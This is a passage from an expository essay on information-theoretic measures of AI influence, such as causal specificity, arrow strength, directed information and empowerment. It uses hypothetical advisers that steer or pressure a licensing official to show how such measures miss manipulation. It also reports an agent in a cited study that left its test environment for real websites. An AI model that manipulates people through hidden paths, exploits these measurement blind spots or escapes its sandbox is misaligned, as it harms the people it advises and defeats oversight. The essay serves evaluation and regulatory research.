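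Bourrat objects that applying this rule case by case makes similar cases hard to compare. In the bacteria with four variants, the rule would merge the two that give resistance, so "making the gene resistant" would mean inserting one of two sequences at random. In the other strain, it would mean inserting a particular sequence. Bourrat would instead choose one level of detail for a whole class of cases, though this leaves open which class to use. Similarly, a phrasing that makes no difference to a licensing official might matter a lot to a hospital patient, so testers comparing the two cases should keep all the wordings separate in both.

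Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, measure proportionality as I(C; E) / H(C, E). This equals 1 minus Bourrat's normalised variation of information, so the same formula measures both proportionality and one-to-one specificity. They also point out that the formula is symmetric, which is the main reason not to use it to measure influence. It combines how much we can learn about the effect from the cause with how much we can learn about the cause from the effect, whereas influence runs in one direction. For influence they prefer I(C; E) / H(E), the share of the uncertainty about the effect that the cause removes.

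The choice matters if tone has some effect. Suppose the AI phrases half its recommendations firmly and half tentatively. The official always follows the firm ones but follows the tentative ones only three times in four. The rest of the time, the official picks the next option on the list.

| Description of the cause | Information about the decision (bits) | Share of uncertainty removed | Proportionality |
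|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and tone | 1.59 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Recommendation only | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The description without tone is more proportional, but it leaves out 0.14 bits of real influence. Gebharter and Eronen show that a coarser description can be more proportional than a finer one but can never remove more of the uncertainty about the effect. A tester looking for manipulation should therefore be cautious about simplifying the description, because manipulation may well work through tone and timing rather than through the recommendation. Under Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz's rule, testers would keep tone in the description if they gave priority to preserving information over lowering entropy.

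### Stability

A causal relation is stable if it holds as background conditions change. The mutation behind Huntington's disease causes illness in almost any environment, while the mutations behind malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction with fever and rigid muscles, usually cause illness only when a person is given a general anaesthetic.

Two offices can have the same overall score but differ in stability. In the first, the official follows the AI on busy days, which are half of all days, and decides alone on the rest. In the second, the official tosses a coin for each application, following the AI on heads and deciding alone on tails. If testers set the recommendation at random, the decision matches it five times in eight in both offices, and the recommendation scores 0.45 bits overall. But in the first office it scores 2 bits on busy days and 0 on other days, while in the second it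 scores 0.45 bits every day.

Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz distinguish a background condition's direct effect on the outcome from its effect on the relation between cause and outcome. One way to detect the second kind of effect in bits is to compare the average of the scores within each condition with the score for all conditions together. In the first office the average is 1 bit, well above the overall score of 0.45, and in the second the two are equal. But the comparison can miss such an effect. In Calcott's radio with eight stations, the dial scores 3 bits when the radio is on and none when it is off. The average and the overall score are both 1.5 bits, because silence already shows that the radio is off.

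Listing the score for each condition exposes the problem with the radio, but it doesn't show whether the same message has the same effect in every condition. If two offices number the four licences differently, "option 3" leads to a different decision in each, even though the AI's message scores 2 bits in both. Testers would need the separate scores, the overall score and preferably the full table of probabilities for each condition.

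The meaning of stability depends on which condition varies. If an AI's advice has the same effect on officials who have just seen strong evidence against it, they are probably not weighing the evidence. An effect that appears only when officials are tired or working alone is also a warning. Good advice should influence a careful official about as much whether they are tired or rested, but much less when there is good evidence against it. The official in the original licence office follows every recommendation, so the relation between recommendation and decision is perfectly stable under SERVING, STEERING and SCRAMBLING.

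### Sufficiency, necessity and effective information

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, compared a dozen measures from fields including philosophy, psychology and statistics, and found that nearly all combine sufficiency and necessity, or generalisations of the two. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is P(e | c), the probability of the effect when the cause occurs. Its necessity is 1 − P(e | not c), the probability that the effect fails to occur without the cause. The one exception was a measure of how much a system changes when a single binary digit in its state flips. Comolatti and Hoel did not try to break that measure down.

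Measures that combine sufficiency and necessity can give different results for the same case. Suppose an AI's approval always leads to a licence, but the official would grant 80% of those licences anyway. The approval has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.2. The philosopher Ellery Eells's measure, sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, gives 0.2. The psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure divides that figure by the necessity and gives 1, because the approval produces a licence in every case where there would otherwise have been none. A limit of 0.5 would therefore allow this AI if regulators used Eells's measure but not if they used Cheng's.

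The generalised ingredients describe a whole set of causes and effects. Determinism is high if each cause has a predictable effect, and degeneracy is high if many causes lead to the same few effects. For n possible causes and n possible effects,

determinism = 1 − H(E | C) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

effective information = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

Multiplying out gives H(E) − H(E | C), which is the mutual information between C and E. Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced effective information in 2003. It treats all the causes as equally likely, so it is the same as specificity in *Measuring Causal Specificity* when the causes have equal probabilities. Splitting effective information into two parts gives another way to tell apart the small radios in the previous section.

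| Radio | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two settings, each with its own station | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four settings, each with its own station | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Four settings, two for each of two stations | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four settings and a worn dial | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Comolatti and Hoel share Weber's worry that equal probabilities give far-fetched possibilities too much weight. In their example, a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, and under equal probabilities she is as likely to water it as your friend is. Testing every possibility can also take too much computing power. Comolatti and Hoel favour giving equal weight to the states close to the actual one and none to the rest. This is similar to Weber's proposal to count only normal changes, and it also requires someone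 to decide what counts as close.

In their own test system, the measures behaved similarly with equal probabilities, observed frequencies or this local weighting. This offers limited reassurance to anyone measuring an AI, because STEERING's score depends entirely on which of the three they use.

Sufficiency and necessity are more useful when the cause is the official's purpose instead of the AI's recommendation. Eells's measure then shows how much having a purpose raises the probability of the decision that meets it. Under SERVING it is 1, because the decision that meets a purpose always follows that purpose and never follows another. Under STEERING it is 0, because the decision is the same whatever the purpose. Under SCRAMBLING it is −1/3, because the decision that meets a purpose never follows that purpose but does follow one of the other three. Effective information from purpose to decision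 is 2 bits under both SERVING and SCRAMBLING. Eells's measure distinguishes them only because someone has specified which decision meets which purpose, which a measure in bits doesn't take into account.

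## Measuring influence along a particular causal path

A message can change a decision by informing someone and also by frightening them. The total effect combines the two, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It can even be zero when both are strong, if they push in opposite directions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes Hesslow's example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of clots. If the two effects balanced exactly, a trial that counted only clots would find no difference between women who took the pill and women who didn't.

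### Two paths that cancel out

Suppose an AI sends the licensing official one of two messages about a food stall, each half the time. In one, the AI writes that the stall is safe and leaves the decision to the official. In the other, it writes that the stall is a fire risk, but adds that officials who follow their own judgment in such cases get into trouble. The message M sets both the official's belief B about the danger and the pressure P to act against that belief. Without pressure, the official licenses stalls they believe are safe and refuses those they believe are dangerous, but under pressure they do the opposite.

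| Official believes the stall is | Pressure | Decision | When this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | Grant | After the first message |
| Safe | Yes | Refuse | Never |
| Dangerous | No | Refuse | Never |
| Dangerous | Yes | Grant | After the second message |

If 1 stands for danger, pressure and refusal, the decision D is B xor P, where xor ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. B and P both copy M, so they are always equal and D is always 0.

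The message has a specificity of 0 bits for the decision, because the official grants the licence whichever message arrives. A limit on total influence would therefore allow this AI, even though half the time it gets the official to license a stall the official believes is dangerous.

Measuring the belief's influence instead of the message's doesn't help, because the belief also scores 0 bits. If testers could set the belief and leave everything else alone, the pressure would still follow the message, so the official would refuse half the time whatever belief they chose. Changing the belief would reverse every decision, but the direction would depend on the pressure, so the reversals would cancel out in the average.

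### Holding other variables fixed

The obvious remedy is to hold the pressure fixed and then vary the belief. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, built this into a measure called information flow. When nothing is held fixed, information flow is the same as specificity with the cause's actual frequencies as the intervention distribution. The flow from X to Y when someone also sets Z is

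I(X → Y | do(Z)) = Σ p(z) p(x | do(z)) p(y | do(x), do(z)) log₂ [p(y | do(x), do(z)) / q(y | z)],

where the sum runs over all values of x, y and z, and q(y | z) = Σ p(x′ | do(z)) p(y | do(x′), do(z)) is the average distribution of Y once Z is set. In other words, testers set Z, vary X with the frequencies it has under that setting, and measure how much X then determines Y. They repeat this for each value of Z and average the results.

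If testers hold the pressure fixed, the decision either copies the message or reverses it, so the flows from message to decision and from belief to decision are both 1 bit. Ay and Polani use the same arrangement of two copies and an xor to show how correlation and causation can differ.

Holding a variable fixed can also reduce the flow. If part of a message works only through belief, holding the belief fixed removes that part's contribution. Ay and Polani find this reduction intuitive, but they consider the increase in the xor example unlike the flow of a material.

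To calculate information flow, testers need to know how people would respond to combinations of causes that may never occur. In an example adapted from Ay and Polani, the second message presses the official to refuse. One official follows the belief regardless of the pressure. Another follows the belief when it agrees with the pressure and tosses a coin when it doesn't. Belief and pressure never disagree in practice, so the two officials' records are identical. But with the pressure held fixed, the flow from belief to decision is 1 bit for the first official and 0.31 bits for the second.

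Information flow gives a strange result when one path feeds into another. Suppose that in the original xor example the message creates pressure first, and the pressure then makes the official believe the stall is dangerous. Holding the pressure fixed now fixes the belief as well, so the flow from belief to decision falls from 1 bit to 0, even though the official's records and way of deciding haven't changed.

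### Cutting an arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues object to this result in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012). They argue that the strength of an arrow should depend only on how the effect responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs. By their argument, it shouldn't matter whether pressure produces belief or a message produces both.

Their own measure treats the arrow from X to Y as a wire. They cut the wire and feed Y a random value of X, which has X's usual frequencies but is independent of everything else. They then compare the new distribution with the original using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D(P‖Q). This is the average number of extra bits it takes to describe outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. If Z stands for the other direct causes of Y, the strength of the arrow is

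C(X → Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [P(y | x, z) / Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)].

Janzing and colleagues use a vaccine example to explain the cut. Older people are more eager to get the vaccine, but it works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection is like giving out the same number of doses at random. The strength of the arrow measures how much this would change the pattern of infections.

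In the xor example, cutting the arrow from belief to decision makes the official decide as if the belief came from some other day's file, while the pressure stays the same. The probability of granting the licence falls from 1 to 1/2, so the strength is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. Cutting the arrow from pressure also gives 1 bit, and so does cutting both arrows, because the decision becomes a coin toss in each case. The two strengths therefore aren't shares of a total. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that Janzing and colleagues never intended arrow strength to measure how much a cause contributes to an outcome.

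Calculating this measure also requires knowing how the official would respond to combinations that never happen, which records can't show. When an effect has only one direct cause, as in the original licence office, the measure reduces to mutual information and gives the same scores as specificity with actual frequencies, including zero for STEERING.

Arrow strength can miss an influence that has backup routes. Suppose an AI gives the same yes-or-no advice, with equal odds, to three colleagues who each pass it on to an official. The official follows the majority. Cutting one arrow changes nothing because the other two colleagues still agree, so each arrow has a strength of zero. The strength is 0.42 bits when two arrows are cut together and 1 bit when all three are. A rule that capped each route separately would let this AI control every decision.

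Researchers call the three colleagues redundant causes, because each carries the same information about the effect. Causes are synergistic if together they carry information that none carries alone. If belief and pressure varied independently in the xor example, neither would help predict the decision, but together they would determine it. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024) splits the entropy of an effect into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, plus a "leak" for unobserved causes. The method needs only observational data, which avoids the cost and ethical problems of interventions. But it would find nothing in the official's actual records, because the decision never varies in them and so has no entropy to split.

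Arrow strengths can also add up to more information than a message contains. If an AI sends the same yes-or-no message to 1,000 people and each copies it, the arrows have a combined strength of 1,000 bits, although the message carries only one bit. That may suit a regulator worried about mass persuasion, but a cap on the total would then depend on the size of the audience.

### The effect of one particular message

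The measures so far average over everything the AI might send. Schamberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Winning has a large effect on how much someone spends, but so few people win that the lottery scores almost nothing in bits. They therefore measure the effect of a single value x:

total effect of x = D( p(Y | do(x)) ‖ Σ p(x′) p(Y | do(x′)) ).

The total effect of setting X to x compares the outcomes when someone sets X to x with the outcomes when X varies as usual. Its average over all values of x is the information flow from X to Y. In the LOCKING case, for example, the total effect of using the rarely used lock is the 6.6 bits given earlier, rather than the average of 0.08 bits.

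The total effect can then be split by path. Let Z be a mediator, a variable through which some of the influence passes. For the path through Z, Schamberg and colleagues keep X at x but let Z vary as it usually would:

effect through Z = D( p(Y | do(x)) ‖ Σ p(x′) p(z | do(x′)) p(Y | do(x), z) ).

For everything that bypasses Z, they do the reverse. Z varies as it would under x, while X otherwise takes its usual values:

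effect bypassing Z = D( p(Y | do(x)) ‖ Σ p(x′) p(z | do(x)) p(Y | do(x′), z) ).

In the xor example, let Z be the belief, so the effect that bypasses Z is the effect of pressure. Each message then has a total effect of 0 bits, but an effect of 1 bit through belief and 1 bit through pressure. The two path effects don't add up to the total because each is measured as a divergence, which is never negative, so they can't cancel when added. If informing the official is legitimate and pressuring them is not, a regulator would want this kind of breakdown.

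To calculate these effects from records, testers must have measured enough background variables to rule out common causes of the message and either the belief or the decision. Assigning messages at random also rules these out. Either way, measuring the effects of rare messages takes a lot of data.

Another problem is that the formula compares each message with what the AI usually sends. Under STEERING, the AI always recommends a full licence, so that recommendation has an effect of zero. If a tester makes the AI recommend option 3 instead, the effect is infinite, because the official then makes a decision that would otherwise have been impossible.

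A version of the measure that conditions on where a message came from has the same weakness. Suppose a manager gives an AI a yes-or-no instruction with equal odds, the AI passes it on to an official, and the AI and the official each make an error 1% of the time. Given the instruction, the AI's message has an effect of 0.004 bits when it matches the instruction and 5.5 bits when it doesn't. Janzing and colleagues' measure gives the arrow from the AI to the official a strength of 0.919 bits in both cases. The conditional version fits the intuition that a faithful messenger isn't responsible for the message. But given the official's purpose, SERVING, STEERING and SCRAMBLING would all score zero, because the measure detects only departures from an AI's usual response to a purpose, and each of these AIs always responds to a given purpose in the same way. It therefore can't distinguish between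 them, since they differ only in what those usual responses are.

### Comparing uncertainty instead of outcomes

Causal information gain, the measure that Simoes and colleagues applied to the ice-cream shop, compares amounts of uncertainty:

I_c = H(Y) − Σ p′(x) H(Y | do(x)).

H(Y) is the ordinary entropy of the effect, and p′ is the intervention distribution. Testers can calculate the measure using only the ordinary frequencies of the effect and its frequencies after each intervention, without knowing about any other path.

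The drawback of causal information gain is that very different outcomes can be equally uncertain. In an example adapted from Schamberg and colleagues, an AI sends a warning about one application in seven. The official refuses 80% of applications after a warning and 10% of the others, or 20% overall. An 80% chance of refusal is as uncertain as a 20% chance, so sending a warning has a causal information gain of zero. By Schamberg and colleagues' measure, its total effect is 1.2 bits.

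Causal information gain, unlike specificity, can also be negative. In the xor example, the decision normally has no uncertainty, but setting the belief makes it a coin toss, so the gain is −1 bit. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) proves that negative values can occur and shows that the measure doesn't obey a causal version of the data processing inequality, the rule that processing a message can't add information. An early cause in a chain can therefore score higher than the later cause that carries all its influence, so the measure is a poor way to trace influence step by step.

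### Conversations

In a conversation, each person's replies affect what the other says next. Directed information, which James Massey introduced for channels with feedback, adds up the influence turn by turn:

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xₜ ; Yₜ | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁).

If X is the AI's side of the conversation and Y is the person's, each term measures how much the AI's messages help predict the person's next reply, beyond what the person's earlier replies do. Testers can estimate this if they have enough transcripts.

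*Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* connects this quantity to interventions with a more general definition. For any two variables S and T,

I(T → S) = D( P(T | S) ‖ P(T | do(S)) ), averaged over S.

Directed information is zero when observing S gives the same prediction for T as setting S would. Despite the arrow in its notation, it measures how misleading it would be to judge the effect of S on T from records alone. If S is the official's belief and T the decision, it is 1 bit, because the records contain no refusals but setting the belief would produce them half the time. The same work proves that testers can work out the effect of S from records by adjusting for a set of background variables that S doesn't affect exactly when the directed information given those variables is zero.

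A positive value doesn't show that one variable causes the other. In the ice-cream shop, the directed information from shorts to sales is 0.56 bits, all of it due to the weather.

Directed information can also miss strong influence. Suppose an AI and its user start with opposite opinions on a yes-or-no question, and at every turn, each adopts the opinion the other just expressed. Both then switch opinions every turn, so the user's own past is enough to predict the next reply, and later turns add nothing to the score. Ay and Polani point out that the same transcript would appear if both parties ignored each other and changed their minds every turn. Telling the two cases apart would require an intervention.

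Occasional copying errors make the influence detectable, but the measure still understates it. Janzing and colleagues show this for transfer entropy, a measure closely related to directed information, and note that directed information has the same problem. If each party miscopies the other 1% of the time, a turn contributes only about 0.06 bits, while the arrow from the AI's message to the user's reply has a strength of 0.919 bits. If an AI and its user echoed each other, the AI would therefore look almost harmless by this measure.

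### Influence through another agent

An AI's action can also affect an outcome through someone else's response to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that proposes treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override them. Suppose the AI proposed treatment C and the patient died, but the patient would probably have lived if the AI had proposed treatment E. E might be the better treatment, or proposing it might only have prompted the clinician to override it with another treatment.

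To separate these explanations, Triantafyllou and colleagues first imagine that the AI had proposed E, and work out what the clinician would have done from then on. They then return to what actually happened and change only the clinician's actions, replacing them with the ones from the imagined case. The AI still proposes C and takes all its later actions as before. The clinician-specific effect is the resulting change in the probability of an outcome:

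effect = P(outcome, with the clinician's actions replaced) − P(outcome, as it actually happened).

The result is a difference in probability, not a number of bits. If the patient died, the actual probability of survival is zero, so the effect on survival is the probability that the patient lives after the replacement.

A simpler measure would block the direct path from the first treatment to the patient and keep the AI's later actions fixed. It would always give zero if the clinician ignored the AI's proposals and looked only at the patient, even though E could change the patient's condition and so change what the clinician does later.

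Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measure on simulated patients with a simulated clinician. They looked at cases where a different action by the AI would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician was set to trust the AI quite a lot, nearly 40% of these actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. Someone judging the AI by the total effect would often have blamed it for a difference that depended on the clinician's response.

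The calculation needs a full causal model, including how chance events would have turned out in the imagined case. Even experimental data can't determine this without further assumptions. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that a higher random input never leads to a lower value of the variable. In another of their simulations, using the wrong order led to large errors.

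### Paths through mental states

When an AI influences a person, the paths run through beliefs, fears and other mental states, which testers can neither set nor observe directly.

A second official might receive the same two messages, form the same beliefs and feel the same pressure, but grant every licence regardless of either. Both arrows into this official's decision have a strength of zero, compared with 1 bit each for the first official. But both officials grant every licence after either message, so their records are identical even if testers send the messages at random. Testers could tell the officials apart only by changing the belief without the pressure, or the pressure without the belief.

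Testers could ask people what they believe, although asking might change the belief or give it more influence on their decision. Even accurate answers can lead to a wrong measurement. Suppose one official in ten is a contrarian who believes the opposite of whatever the AI writes and refuses every licence. The rest believe the AI and grant every licence. Nobody's decision depends on their belief, but Schamberg and colleagues' formula gives an effect of 0.53 bits through belief. This is because the formula uses beliefs that testers observe rather than set, and the officials who disbelieve the AI are also the ones who refuse. Randomising the AI's messages doesn't solve this, because officials' beliefs still depend on whether they are contrarians. Testers would have to identify the contrarians and calculate the effect for them separately.

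A more practical approach is to vary the parts of the message. In the xor example, testers could send the fire warning without the threat, and the threat without the warning. In both cases, the first official would refuse the licence, which would reveal both paths, while the second would still grant it. But this works only if each part of the message changes only one mental state. An official might feel pressured by even a plain warning from the AI because they take it as an instruction. The experiment would then give a useful measure of the warning's effect, but it wouldn't show how much of that effect came from the belief.

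## Empowerment as the most an agent could influence

In the board game Othello, a player with more moves available is usually better off. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, saw the same pattern in a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a chimpanzee of high rank and a person with money in the bank, all of whom have more options than their rivals. They proposed measuring such options in bits. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to what its sensors register afterwards:

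empowerment = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; S),

where S is the later sensor reading and the maximum is over all probability distributions for the sequence of actions. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it.

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes an agent in a maze of 100 squares. With five moves, the agent can reach 11 squares from the worst starting square, which gives it an empowerment of 3.46 bits, and 46 squares from the best, which gives it 5.52 bits.

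Klyubin and colleagues counted only effects that the agent can sense, because they wanted a measure that an animal or robot could work out from its own experience. This restriction makes no sense for a limit on an AI, because an adviser that never learned what the official decided would have zero empowerment, however closely the official followed its advice. The rest of this section therefore uses the version in which S is the later state of the world.

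### Specificity at its highest

Empowerment is the causal specificity of an agent's actions for later states, calculated with the intervention distribution that maximizes the score. This definition removes the need to choose between equal probabilities, actual frequencies or something in between.

In the model of mRNA production, for example, the polymerase scored only 0.08 bits when it was present 99% of the time. Its capacity is 1 bit however often it is actually present, because capacity is calculated with even odds of presence and absence, which give the highest score. The capacity of the DNA sequence still depends on how often the polymerase is present, so maximising avoids having to choose probabilities for the cause, but not for the background conditions.

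Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, call the two kinds of score factual and potential influence. They imagine a city where very few people smoke but smoking always causes lung cancer. Smoking's factual influence on lung cancer is small there, but its potential influence is very high.

Like capacity, equal probabilities ignore how often each setting actually occurs, but Gao and colleagues prefer capacity because listing the same setting twice changes the score under equal probabilities. Suppose an AI can phrase "grant a full licence" in eight ways and each of three other recommendations in one way. If all eleven wordings are equally likely, the wording scores 1.28 bits as a cause of the official's decision. The capacity is 2 bits however many wordings there are. Grouping the wordings into four equally likely recommendations would also give 2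 bits. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) calls this kind of maximum "causal capacity" and likens coarser descriptions of a system to codes that make better use of a channel. Equal probabilities can also rank an early cause in a chain above the later cause that carries all its influence, which capacity never does.

Janzing and colleagues considered capacity as a measure of causal strength but rejected it because it gives weight to settings that rarely or never occur, and the effects of those settings are hard to estimate from sparse data. This is a good reason to avoid capacity when explaining existing records, but a weaker one when the concern is something an AI has not done yet, even though the data are just as sparse.

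Someone must still decide which actions to include. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) takes the maximum only over a chosen set of agents, so testers could limit that set to versions of an AI that a few edits to its instructions would produce. They would then have to defend their choice, much as Weber had to defend an account of what is biologically normal.

### Finding the maximum

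When actions have uncertain results, testers can find the best distribution with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, named after two researchers who published it separately in 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Calculate how often each outcome would then occur overall.
3. For each action, calculate D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that action's outcomes from the overall outcomes.
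4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of D, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of D, which is the mutual information, barely changes.

Suppose an AI can send an official one of three messages. After a firm "grant" the official always grants the licence, after a firm "refuse" the official always refuses, and after a vague message the official tosses a coin. If the AI sends each message with equal probability, half of all decisions are grants. Each firm message then has a D of 1 bit and the vague one has a D of 0, so the algorithm doubles the probability of each firm message, keeps that of the vague one the same, and then rescales all three to sum to 1.

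| Round | Firm "grant" | Firm "refuse" | Vague | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 0.4998 | 0.4998 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

The capacity is 1 bit. The vague message doesn't affect it because its results are a mixture of the other two messages' results, and Gao and colleagues prove that adding such an action never changes the capacity. Their proof also uses a formula that shows when to stop. In any round, the capacity is between the average D and the largest D.

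Salge and colleagues warn that an action that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, so testers who leave the lock off the initial list will never discover that it matters.

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million sequences of ten. An AI that chose among 1,000 possible replies in each of ten messages would have 10³⁰ sequences. Salge and colleagues describe one shortcut, which keeps only the short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extends each of those from where it ends. This makes longer horizons feasible to compute, but the result is an approximation, and a tester who wants to know the most an AI could do can't be sure that the discarded sequences were harmless.

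### Fixed plans and responsive ones

Most work on empowerment assumes that the agent commits to a sequence of actions and carries it out without looking at what happens along the way. Engineers call this open-loop control. A closed-loop agent responds to events, as an AI does when it reads each reply before writing the next message.

An AI's empowerment can be much larger if it can observe its situation before choosing how to act. Suppose an official asks either "Should I grant this?" or "Should I refuse this?", with equal probability, and follows the AI's yes or no. If the AI has to choose its answer before seeing the question, either answer leads to a grant half the time, so its empowerment is zero. If it can read the question first, it can bring about either decision, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

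*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a similar effect in a grid world. An agent that acts blindly in the open centre of the grid is more likely to trigger a reset the longer its sequence of actions. Empowerment calculated from fixed sequences was therefore highest in a corridor in one corner. The agent did best in the centre when it could respond to its current state. Salge and colleagues had expected feedback to make little difference in most settings, but it clearly matters for anything that holds a conversation.

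To include feedback, researchers replace mutual information with directed information and take the maximum over all the ways an agent could respond to events. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out that this figure is never lower than the one for fixed sequences. Taking the maximum also avoids a problem with directed information in transcripts, which was zero when an AI and its user echoed each other. The maximum covers everything the AI could have said, including opinions chosen at random, and a user who echoed those would reveal the influence.

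### Effective empowerment in language-model agents

Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under its actual behaviour. It can't exceed empowerment, which is the maximum of that mutual information over the agent's possible behaviours, including its actual one.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate it for AI agents that read and write text. They define it as

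effective empowerment = average over states s of I(A; S* | s),

where A is the agent's next action and S* is the state a random number of steps later, with distant steps less likely than near ones. They hoped to measure general ability without writing a test for every goal. They also adapt a proof that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward, provided that rewards are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable and the agent tends to choose better actions.

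Counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work well with text, because different sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues instead convert the text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. They then train a neural network to pick out the agent's actual later observation from among decoys taken from other runs. The network makes one set of predictions from the current observation alone and another from the observation and the action. The difference between the two sets' scores is an estimate of how much the action affected what came later.

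They checked the method on two text games, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the answer directly. Across states, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculations. When they reworded the descriptions of the grid, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

Effective empowerment generally rose and fell with performance in these games. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and the agents also earned less reward.

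The results were more mixed in realistic settings. Song and colleagues compared four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. The models included GPT-4o and o3, which newer models have since overtaken. On three of the four kinds of site, the correlation between empowerment and performance was between 0.83 and 0.94. They found no relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had correlations of 0.16 or less.

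On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits on airline tasks, in the same order as their performance. On retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, the order reversed because the smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which counted as influence over the environment.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure would flag an agent gaining access to more than it started with. They hid a username and password on a shopping site and required the agent to log in before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.09. Most of the evidence comes from passwords, since the difference for usernames was not statistically significant. The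 true value can't be negative, so the average for invalid attempts was at least 0.09 bits too low.

The agent needed to log in to do its job, so a high score doesn't show that an action was improper. But a human monitor could use the score to decide where to look. In 40% of its runs on the imitation Reddit site, Qwen left the test environment and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion, because it raised Qwen's score without helping it do the tasks. For someone trying to limit an AI's influence, this behavior may be the most useful thing the measure detected.

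None of these tests involved influencing a person. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment, as they use it, doesn't capture indirect influence over the beliefs, decisions and actions of others, which is most of the influence an adviser has.

### The AI in the licence office

An AI that can either make one of four recommendations or lock the official out can bring about five different outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The ability to lock the official out adds 0.32 bits to the 2 bits from the recommendations, even if the AI never uses it.

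| Case | Effective empowerment if the state includes the purpose (bits) | Effective empowerment if it doesn't (bits) | Empowerment without a lock (bits) | Empowerment with a lock (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERVING | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.32 |
| STEERING | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.32 |
| SCRAMBLING | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.32 |

Effective empowerment depends on whether the official's purpose counts as part of the current state. If it does, all three AIs score zero, because the state already determines what each will recommend. If it doesn't, the scores match those for specificity with actual frequencies. Song and colleagues' agents had positive scores partly because the agents' goals differed between runs and weren't part of the state.

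Empowerment is the same for all three AIs because they have the same options. A related quantity, plasticity, does separate STEERING from the others. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes it as the most information that can flow from an agent's observations to its actions. If we treat the purpose as the AI's observation, SERVING and SCRAMBLING have a plasticity of 2 bits and STEERING has none. A tester could therefore use low plasticity as a warning that an AI is ignoring what the official wants, but this test wouldn't catch an AI that responds to what the official wants with the wrong advice.

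### The case for a cap, and the objections

Researchers have mostly treated empowerment as something for an agent to increase. Klyubin and colleagues summarise the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." A cap on empowerment would instead limit how many options an AI has.

The best argument for capping empowerment is that an AI can't lower its empowerment by behaving well, so it can't pass by being careful while under test. The cap also covers threats that nobody has carried out yet. Frankfurt's neuroscientist, who never intervenes, scored zero on actual variation, but her empowerment is above zero because she could intervene. Actual influence can't exceed empowerment, so the cap limits actual influence too.

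A cap doesn't require anyone to guess the AI's motives either. Developers can meet it by changing what the AI can do, for instance by removing the lock or replacing free text with a short menu.

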